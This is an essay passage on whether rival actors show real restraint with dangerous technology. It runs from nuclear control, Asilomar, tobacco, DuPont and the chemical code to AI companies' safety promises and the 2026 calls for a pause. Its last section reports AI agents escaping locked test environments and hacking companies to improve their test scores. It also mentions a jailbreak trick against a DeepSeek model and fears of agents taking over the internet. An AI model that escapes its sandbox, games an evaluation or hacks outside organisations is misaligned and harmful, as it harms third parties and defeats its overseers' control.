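The United States made a more ambitious offer in June 1946. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all the dangerous stages of atomic production and inspect every country. The authority would be able to punish violators, and no great power could veto the punishment. Once the authority was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

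Baruch appealed to the delegates' common fate, telling them that they had come to choose "between the quick and the dead". His plan put controls first. The Soviet Union replied with a plan in which countries would ban and destroy atomic weapons first and agree on controls later.

The American and Soviet governments both said they wanted a world without the bomb, but each asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have opened the Soviet Union to inspectors while America still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required America to disarm without any way to check that others were not arming. The commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition in the Security Council blocked it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

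Historians disagree about whether a better offer would have succeeded. Some blame Baruch's insistence on removing the veto. Others doubt that Stalin, who had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, would ever have admitted inspectors. According to Nautilus, when Oppenheimer was asked in 1965 about talks to halt the spread of nuclear weapons, he replied that it was "twenty years too late" and that they should have begun the day after the first test.

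In 2021, the AI governance researchers Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe concluded from this episode that radical schemes for controlling a dangerous technology can win broad support, but that this support can be fragile and cynical. Their warning seems to apply to an AI pause, because a government may endorse one in principle while attaching conditions that it expects its rival to reject.

The 1963 test ban required much less. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tried an informal pause, which began in late 1958 and ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Talks on a full ban then stalled over inspections on each side's territory. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets would accept no more than three.

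The negotiators therefore left out underground tests, the only ones that needed such inspections, and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Public fear of fallout and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 helped bring about the treaty. But America's military chiefs accepted it only with assurances that underground testing would continue, and the two superpowers conducted most of their nuclear tests after signing it. France and China didn't sign, and both tested in the atmosphere afterwards.

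The treaty benefited people everywhere by ending almost all fallout from the three countries that signed it. But it is weak evidence of altruism, because those countries gave up little they needed and could easily detect cheating. Its success is more informative about verification. In 2023, the researcher Mauricio Baker examined nuclear agreements for lessons on verifying an AI treaty and concluded that, with enough preparation, the difficulties would be no worse than those countries had managed in nuclear arms control. That preparation would include developing ways to inspect AI chips without exposing companies' secrets.

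### The biologists' pause

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, was preparing to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan on a summer course and warned that the bacteria might spread among people. Berg was indignant but dropped the experiment. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) quotes Mertz as saying she didn't want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people".

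Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier way to join DNA from different organisms, and scientists began calling Berg for materials for experiments that alarmed him. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists around the world to put off the riskiest experiments, such as those that might produce toxic or drug-resistant bacteria. Researchers complied for about seven months. David Baltimore, who signed the letter, set aside his work on polio.

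In February 1975 more than 140 scientists from 16 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume paused experiments with recombinant DNA. They argued until the last evening, when lawyers told them they could be personally liable for an accident. By the next morning the organisers had written rules that sorted experiments into four levels of danger and required stricter laboratory safeguards for the more dangerous ones. Nearly everyone accepted them, and the US National Institutes of Health soon adopted interim rules based on them for the research it funded.

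This case offers the best evidence of goodwill among those in which a group held back. Mertz and Berg changed their plans in 1971, before they faced any legal threat, and the letter's signatories gave up work they could have published. The threat of lawsuits helps explain why the conference ended in agreement, but not why the pause began.

The scientists also had their research to protect. According to Distillations, an article in *Science* had warned that research could face restrictions if the public came to doubt scientists' sense of responsibility. After the conference, Berg campaigned against proposals for tighter legal control, and members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by 1978. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure who had signed the letter, later called the pause "a silly emotional response".

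Commercial interests were also already present. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, points out that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause, and that Berg knew about it. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In the race that followed to clone the insulin gene, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new safety rules.

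Scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from this record. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) argues that the early history of the rules shows that scientists can regulate themselves. An essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society calls Asilomar a "near-mythic" precedent, and other critics object that the scientists reduced a social question to a technical one and excluded most of the people the technology might affect. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at the meeting, said in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that participants were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work".

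Both sides can be partly right, since the favourable evidence comes mostly from the pause and the damaging evidence mostly from the commercial race that followed. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* makes the same distinction when it compares Asilomar with AI, arguing that rival scientists may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max airliner because of pressure to catch up with Airbus.

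The Center on Long-Term Risk's study lists conditions that make self-governance more likely, including an obvious danger, a small field, a government that looks ready to step in, and support from gatekeepers such as scientific journals. Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI, so in that respect the field is small. But journals have no power over a company that can sell its results without publishing them.

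Even a small field of scientists can fail to cooperate. The study also includes the 1939 effort by Leo Szilard and other physicists to keep findings on nuclear fission secret from Germany. Szilard asked his colleagues not to publish, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris did so anyway, and American journals began withholding such papers only in 1940.

### Companies whose products did harm

American cigarette makers had far more to lose than the biologists. By 1953, studies of smokers and experiments on mice had linked smoking to cancer. In January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They called their customers' health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to pay for research and cooperate with health authorities.

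The tobacco companies gave up little by making the statement, and it helped them because it sounded like a sacrifice. For decades, they used the research body they had set up to sustain doubt about the dangers of smoking. In 2006 a federal judge found that they had conspired to deceive the public about those dangers. *The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares the tobacco companies' funding of academic research with technology companies' funding of research on AI ethics. The comparison is weaker for existential risk, because several AI leaders have publicised the danger, while the cigarette makers denied that their product was dangerous.

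DuPont's case is more encouraging and much more disputed. The company was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, but it also led the industry's opposition to further controls.

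In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont endorsed international limits the following year. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required countries to halve their production of CFCs, and in March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making them altogether. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits the treaty with ending 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

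DuPont says it followed the science. The phase-out came less than a week after an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and a company official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives more weight to profit. CFCs had become a low-margin business after American consumers and regulators turned against aerosols in the 1970s, and DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers wouldn't pay that while the cheaper chemicals remained legal. An international limit would therefore create a market for substitutes, where DuPont's research gave it an advantage. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont patented a process for making the leading substitute in 1980 and applied for more than 20 related patents around the time of the treaty.

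The historian Edward Parson disputes that substitutes came first. In Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), he says DuPont described them in both 1979 and 1986 as possible in principle but expensive and years away. The threat of regulation prompted the research, and the main breakthroughs came after governments had agreed to halve production. He also says the American companies had accepted only a freeze and "screamed bloody murder" when negotiators went further.

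Smith (1998) gives a third account, in which DuPont lobbied from 1986 to 1988 for deeper cuts than countries had planned. But her main evidence is a remark at a 1990 congressional hearing about an announcement DuPont had made a little over a year earlier, after it had decided to stop production. Parson's account fits the dates better. It also fits DuPont's reply when three senators asked it in early 1988 to stop production. The company told them that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts, only weeks before it announced the phase-out.

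DuPont's conduct around 1980 is perhaps the best test of its motives. The threat of American regulation faded, and within about a year DuPont and its competitors stopped their research on substitutes. A company moved mainly by concern for the public might have continued. But scientists had also lowered their estimates of ozone loss from more than 10% to between 2% and 4%, so even a conscientious company had less reason to hurry.

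DuPont sacrificed little by phasing out CFCs. Smith puts them at 2% of the company's sales, and in a later report DuPont said that ending production would have "no meaningful impact" on its results. It was still making some CFCs in 1995, which it said the US government had asked it to do. Concern for the ozone layer may well have influenced the scientists and managers who recommended the phase-out, but they weren't asking the company to accept a large loss.

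Maxwell and Briscoe call DuPont's alignment with environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy", much like what critics of an AI slowdown call bootleggers and Baptists. The coalition did a great deal of good, but DuPont didn't get everything it wanted, because Congress taxed its windfall profits and limited some of its substitutes. Falkner (2005) argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that companies' choices of technology shaped the treaty as governments tightened it. Rich countries also set up a fund to help poorer ones change over, and this payment made restraint easier to accept.

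### A code without penalties

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. In 1989 the American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to adopt. The code contained more than 100 practices but set no pollution targets, and companies chose their own goals and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that ignored the code, but had never done so.

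King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. They measured how far each company's pollution was above or below the level expected for plants of the same size and type. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members cut pollution more slowly than non-members in one version of the analysis, and no faster in another that allowed for lasting differences between companies.

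The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report great progress. But members improved no faster than they had before 1990, while the rest of the industry began improving faster.

Companies that join a code may differ from those that stay out in ways that also affect how fast they improve. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticise the earlier study's handling of this problem and try to correct for it. For example, if pressure from regulators in New Jersey leads a company to join, that pressure doesn't directly clean up its plant in Louisiana, so researchers can use the Louisiana plant to measure the effect of joining. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they again found no reduction in pollution relative to output on average. In several versions of their analysis, membership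 raised toxic air pollution by 7% to 9%, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress.

These results don't show that the executives who wrote the code were insincere. The companies joined forces to protect their shared reputation, and a polluter could benefit from a better one without polluting less. Competition law also limited how far the association could punish its members, and AI companies would face the same problem if they tried to police a joint slowdown.

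King and Lenox contrast the code with the nuclear power industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which by most accounts did make reactors safer. The institute had fewer members, and regulation limited competition between them. It could also report a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government agency that licenses reactors. One scholar called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute had reported plants twice, and in one case the commission inspected the plant and shut it down.

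## What AI companies promised and what they did under competition

Chemical companies that joined Responsible Care graded their own progress, and AI companies have mostly done the same. In 2023, leading developers made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on these commitments, based on what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

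A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose this would also score zero. The scores are weak evidence about restraint in any case, because none of the eight commitments required a company to stop building AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have each made a promise that did require stopping.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In 2018, when it was still a small nonprofit laboratory, OpenAI published a charter that committed it to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI said it feared a race in the last stage of development, with no time for safety.

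This promise suits a company that cares more about the outcome than about who achieves it. In the build-or-pause game, a player who thinks a rival's victory is as good as its own has no reason to build first. But OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival shared its values, and the clause required nothing of it while nobody was close to AGI. In the same charter, OpenAI also committed to staying at the cutting edge because it believed that advocating safety would not be enough.

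OpenAI needed outside money to stay at the frontier of AI. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm and capped what investors could earn. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI presented the cap as a check on its own incentives, along with the clause in its charter about assisting other organizations instead of racing them. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, investors put in another $6.6 billion late that year on the condition that their money would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more conventional business without the caps.

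In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control and run charitable projects. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated for most of the following year before they agreed not to object to a revised plan. The table draws on the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the change.

| | 2019 to 2025 | OpenAI's proposal, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
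|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What can the nonprofit control? | Management | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's powers | It appoints the directors and can halt releases |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No, apart from its safety powers |
| Does the promise to stop and assist remain? | Yes | OpenAI did not mention it | Yes, as part of the charter |
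| What is the nonprofit's share? | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, with more if the share price rises tenfold |

The attorneys general had this influence only because OpenAI had started as a charity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Most AI companies have no such official watching them. The clause survived because the law let two officials insist on it, which fits the view that only binding rules hold. But Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI left the clause out of the new company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to become legally binding. The group also worries that the nonprofit's extra shares reward speed, because the nonprofit gets them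 only if the share price rises tenfold within 15 years.

OpenAI's leaders deny that they gave up the mission for money. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes the new structure as a way for the mission and commercial success to advance together. Altman testified similarly at the 2026 trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival. He said he hoped the nonprofit would do even better as the company did well, according to Geo News' *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (2026). The jury never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charitable trust, because it found that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026).

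The clause became harder to honor in 2026, when a rival that advertised its concern for safety caught up with OpenAI. That April, Altman (2026) published new principles, in *Our principles*, that leave out the promise to step aside. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) points out the omission and notes that investors by then valued Anthropic at about as much as OpenAI. A few weeks later Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, estimated a roughly 60% chance that AI would be able to improve itself without human help by the end of 2028. That estimate is close to the charter's trigger, though it covers a longer period and a different milestone.

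Altman's explanation appeals to the public good. He argues that the pursuit of AGI "makes people do crazy things" and that the remedy is to share the technology widely so that nobody controls it. Someone who believes this would think it dangerous to let a single project lead, however careful it was. But the same belief would justify competing against anyone, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI would ever have stepped aside. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve safety problems before going further. In effect, he has replaced a promise that OpenAI could keep alone with one that depends on others.

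The company still has to follow the charter under its agreements with the states. In a September review, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to confirm that it stands by the clause and to explain how it would carry it out. The review found some sign that the nonprofit's powers are real. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, testified that the committee had formally asked for delays to two models and had met no resistance. But such delays are routine safety measures, since a company can release the model later. The review also found no evidence that the committee had its own staff.

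### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, but he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, and it owed its duty to humanity, with no obligation to maximise investors' returns.

Microsoft's executives heard about Altman's dismissal one minute before the public did, according to Fortune (2023). Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports, from the testimony of Microsoft's chief executive, that the company joined other investors in pressing for Altman's return, then offered him a job, and later offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. More than 500 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many of them also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged the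 sale "as good as dead" without Altman.

Money was not the only reason staff signed. An employee who expected most colleagues to leave had reason to sign regardless of their opinion of Altman, because the company would have had little value or influence without those colleagues. Concern for the public also led at least one employee to support Altman, whom the board distrusted. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety, according to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms.

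Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman and voted to remove him. He then signed the letter too and said he regretted his part in the removal. In 2026 he stood by the dismissal but testified that he had not wanted OpenAI to be destroyed, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He owned a large stake in OpenAI, so his motives are also hard to separate.

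The dismissal may not have been about restraint. OpenAI published the conclusions of a law firm that reviewed the decision. The firm found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not out of concern about safety or the pace of development, and that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company. Helen Toner, one of those directors, later partly contradicted the firm's findings, saying that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

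Either way, the episode is the closest thing to a test of Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that a company and its investors would resist a leader who tried to shut it down. Although the directors didn't try to slow OpenAI's work, they still lost within a week. A more altruistic board would have faced the same pressure, because its power depended on employees who could leave and on a partner that could hire them all.

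### Signatures, bills and campaign money

In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the statement on extinction risk, and Altman told the US Senate that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models. Signing a statement requires little sacrifice, so the three companies' positions on actual laws are better evidence.

The first big test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Google opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, won several, and then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two eminent AI researchers who had also signed the statement but did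 not run companies, supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The pattern suggests that having a company to protect made signatories less willing to accept binding rules, though it includes only four or five people. Amodei has given a reason that doesn't depend on profit. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody knew in 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so rules written early risked missing the worst of them. He says this has happened at his own company, where requirements that hardly matter take up nearly all the effort of compliance.

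In 2025 Anthropic supported a milder California law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. OpenAI asked Newsom to count companies as compliant if they had accepted similar federal or European arrangements. By June 2026 Amodei wanted much more, proposing mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. Altman had moved the other way, telling senators in 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead.

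SB 53 also shows how a weak law can change what a company promises. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied. Fortune (2026) put the potential fines in the millions of dollars, far less than a company expects to gain by leading the race. Three months later OpenAI published a new framework to comply with the law. According to Not For Private Gain, it leaves out the promise in OpenAI's older, voluntary framework to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. Because SB 53 enforces frameworks that companies write themselves, a careful lawyer will advise them to promise less.

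Companies and their leaders also spent on the November 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, opposed candidates who favoured strict state rules on AI. Its early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The fund argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safety rules.

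Anthropic's $20 million gift to get its own industry regulated looks more altruistic than paying to prevent regulation. But it was about one fifty-thousandth of the company's value a few months later, so it is weak evidence of altruism. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, says Anthropic wants rules that would suppress cheaper competitors.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to stop

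Anthropic's promise was more direct than OpenAI's. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company committed to stop training more powerful models if it lacked adequate safety measures for them, whatever its competitors were doing. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone, and that promises to act alone made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic says it will delay development if it is leading the race and its leaders think the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also publishes regular reports on the risks.

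Kaplan's argument applies even to altruists, because in the build-or-pause game a player who cares about a rival as much as about itself still gains nothing by pausing while the rival builds. That result assumes that a second builder adds no danger, but Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, warned that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models faster, without prudent safety measures. If Anthropic's presence makes the race closer, Anthropic could do some good by stopping even if nobody followed.

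Anthropic's answer is that its side should get far enough ahead that it can be cautious. The paper recommended tighter controls on chip exports to give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. It defended this partly on safety grounds, noting that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. In one test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Such figures give an altruist some reason to want Anthropic ahead of DeepSeek, but much less reason to want it ahead of OpenAI or Google, its closest rivals.

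The same month, Anthropic kept a different promise at a cost. The US Department of Defense wanted it to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The company refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI signed its own deal with the department the next day. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. After that deal, some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude, so the refusal may have cost Anthropic less than it feared, but the company could hardly have counted on that.

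The two decisions are hard to explain by greed alone. Anthropic gave up revenue in one and refused to give up its place in the race in the other, as one would expect from leaders who believe the world is safer with their company at the front. But ambitious leaders who only wanted to win would hold on to the lead just as firmly.

Some former supporters of both companies conclude that almost anyone would rationalise breaking such a promise with billions of dollars at stake. Others reply that most people would refuse to risk everyone's lives for money, and the people who end up running AI companies are unusual. If the second group is right, appeals to ordinary decency might work well on the public but badly on the few people who make the decisions.

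### A model that Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. Criminals could have used the same ability, so the company did not release the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 40 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could repair their systems first. By June it had extended the programme to about 150. With the model's help, Mozilla's Firefox team fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025.

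Anthropic gave up sales and protected people who would never become its customers, which is some evidence of goodwill. Critics reply that the organisations it chose were among its best potential customers and that calling a model too dangerous to sell is excellent advertising. Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing".

The restriction slowed sales but not development. In March, before the announcement, Anthropic surveyed 130 of its research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the model as without any AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports the survey, says the true gain was probably somewhat lower. Even so, the company was using the model to build its successors while the public waited. A company that holds back a product may therefore still be unwilling to hold back research, which is much harder.

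### "We would stop if the others did"

In *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that AI might soon be able to design and train its own successors, and that people could then lose control of it. They thought the world should have the option of a pause, and Anthropic made its conditional pledge to join one in this paper. They wrote that one company could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it would change who was in front without starting the wider discussion that was missing.

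The timing of the call for a pause made many readers suspicious. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public three days before the post, and released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after it. Fortune (2026) reported the call alongside the planned listing, and an analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) called the post strategic marketing. A pause would need China's agreement, but three weeks before the post Anthropic had been urging the United States to lengthen its lead over China.

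Ojha, in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, finds Anthropic's position almost comically awkward but also "basic game theory", since stopping alone would mostly help its rivals. Some people who want a pause disagree. They propose that Anthropic stop developing more capable models for about three months, put everyone to work on safety, let outsiders verify this, and ask other companies to join. Altman and Hassabis have both said they would stop if their rivals did, and a public halt would put pressure on them to do so. Governments might also take notice, as they did after Anthropic held back Mythos, when the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a national AI safety institute.

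The build-or-pause game gives a rough estimate of how likely a rival must be to follow for stopping first to be worthwhile. A company that stops loses 0.95 if its rival carries on and gains 0.45 if the rival stops too, so the chance must be above 0.95 ÷ 1.4, or 68%. A three-month pause would put only part of the race at risk. If it risked a tenth of the 0.95 loss and could still lead to lasting restraint, a 17% chance would be enough.

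But a selfish rival would follow only if the danger was above the critical risk of 10% and the rival expected the first company to stay stopped. Relatedly, opponents of an immediate pause say that pausing would work better later, once more researchers at more companies are worried. They add that a company can make such a gesture only once, and that a halt over general fears would impress outsiders less than one over a specific danger like the Mythos security flaws.

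Supporters of a lone pause also question whether Anthropic's lead matters as much as the company thinks. They argue that if alignment is easy, whoever leads will manage it, since nobody wants to lose control of their own AI, and if it is extremely hard, everyone will fail. This leaves out the cases in between, where a careful company might succeed and a careless one fail, and Anthropic's strategy depends on those cases. The argument also leaves out what the winner might do with an AI that obeys it.

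Favaro and Clark don't estimate the chance that rivals would follow, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic rejected a bad risk or one that was worth taking but would have required sacrifice.

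## The calls to slow down, July to December 2026

When Anthropic offered in June to pause alongside its rivals, it was mainly worried about what AI might soon be able to do. Over the summer, developers reported things their systems had already done, and these reports made it much easier to argue for a slowdown to people outside the industry.

### Break-ins during safety tests

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the internet. They hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a test of their hacking skills, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI had given the agents fewer safeguards than its public products to measure the most they could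 do, so the episode is weak evidence of how a customer's chatbot behaves. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause its training.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar cases at other developers. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta reported a break-in on 5 August and blamed a faulty test setup. Google disclosed on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked, that Gemini had got into three companies in May.

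In Tan's model of the race, leaders who trust their own safety work more than a rival's have an extra reason to press ahead. After that summer, four of the leading developers had much less reason to trust their own work more. Amodei wrote that every leading company should act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it.

### The staff statement and two resignations

On 28 July employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A GitHub user's copy of the public list of signatories from that day has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki,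 OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division. By the next day the total had reached 1,224, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

If Anthropic had about as many employees then as in November, roughly one in ten signed. Most signatories risked little, since several of their bosses also signed and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. They also wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", so they had not promised to do anything. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously, which suggests that some expected trouble. Each company could still learn something about its rivals' staff from the statement, and in the Dal Bó experiment, moral messages worked partly by changing what people expected of others.

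Two Anthropic researchers took the harder step of resigning. Jon Benton left around the start of September, saying that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement, left about a week later and warned that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", according to Business Standard. Departing employees normally keep the shares they have already earned and lose the rest. How much the two gave up isn't public, but the average employee's equity was worth $44 million when the company listed in November.

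Neither stopped the work, just as Joseph Rotblat didn't when he left the Manhattan Project. But Rotblat couldn't tell even his colleagues why he was leaving, whereas Coxon's warning spread far beyond the industry. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun said that the singers Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers had posted about it.

### Amodei's essay and the answers to it

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought calls for a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up the creation of the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable group of agents could take over the internet within six to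 twelve months.

His plan had three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with their governments' help where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The easiest was a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and the hardest was a general pause.

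Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. He also wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he later put at rarely more than six to twelve months. The plan's first two steps therefore can't provide the extra time he wants unless China also slows down or is held back by export controls, which he wants to keep.

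*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of the day. Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. An hour later Musk, who had not joined that summer's industry-wide calls, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and soon promised to let evaluators in too. Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work. In an interview released the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

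The endorsements may not have been purely altruistic. Elections were 51 days away, some members of Congress were pressing for a session on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

Reactions outside the leading companies were less favorable. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". President Trump called the whole thing a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, raised a version of the cartel objection, that a few powerful companies from one country would be setting the limits for everyone.

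Berkowitz reported that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart, and the discussion on ChinaTalk described the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot as carrying on as before. During a Chinese state visit to Washington that month, the two governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. The hotline would help after an accident but would not require either side to slow down.

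### The accord and its deadlines

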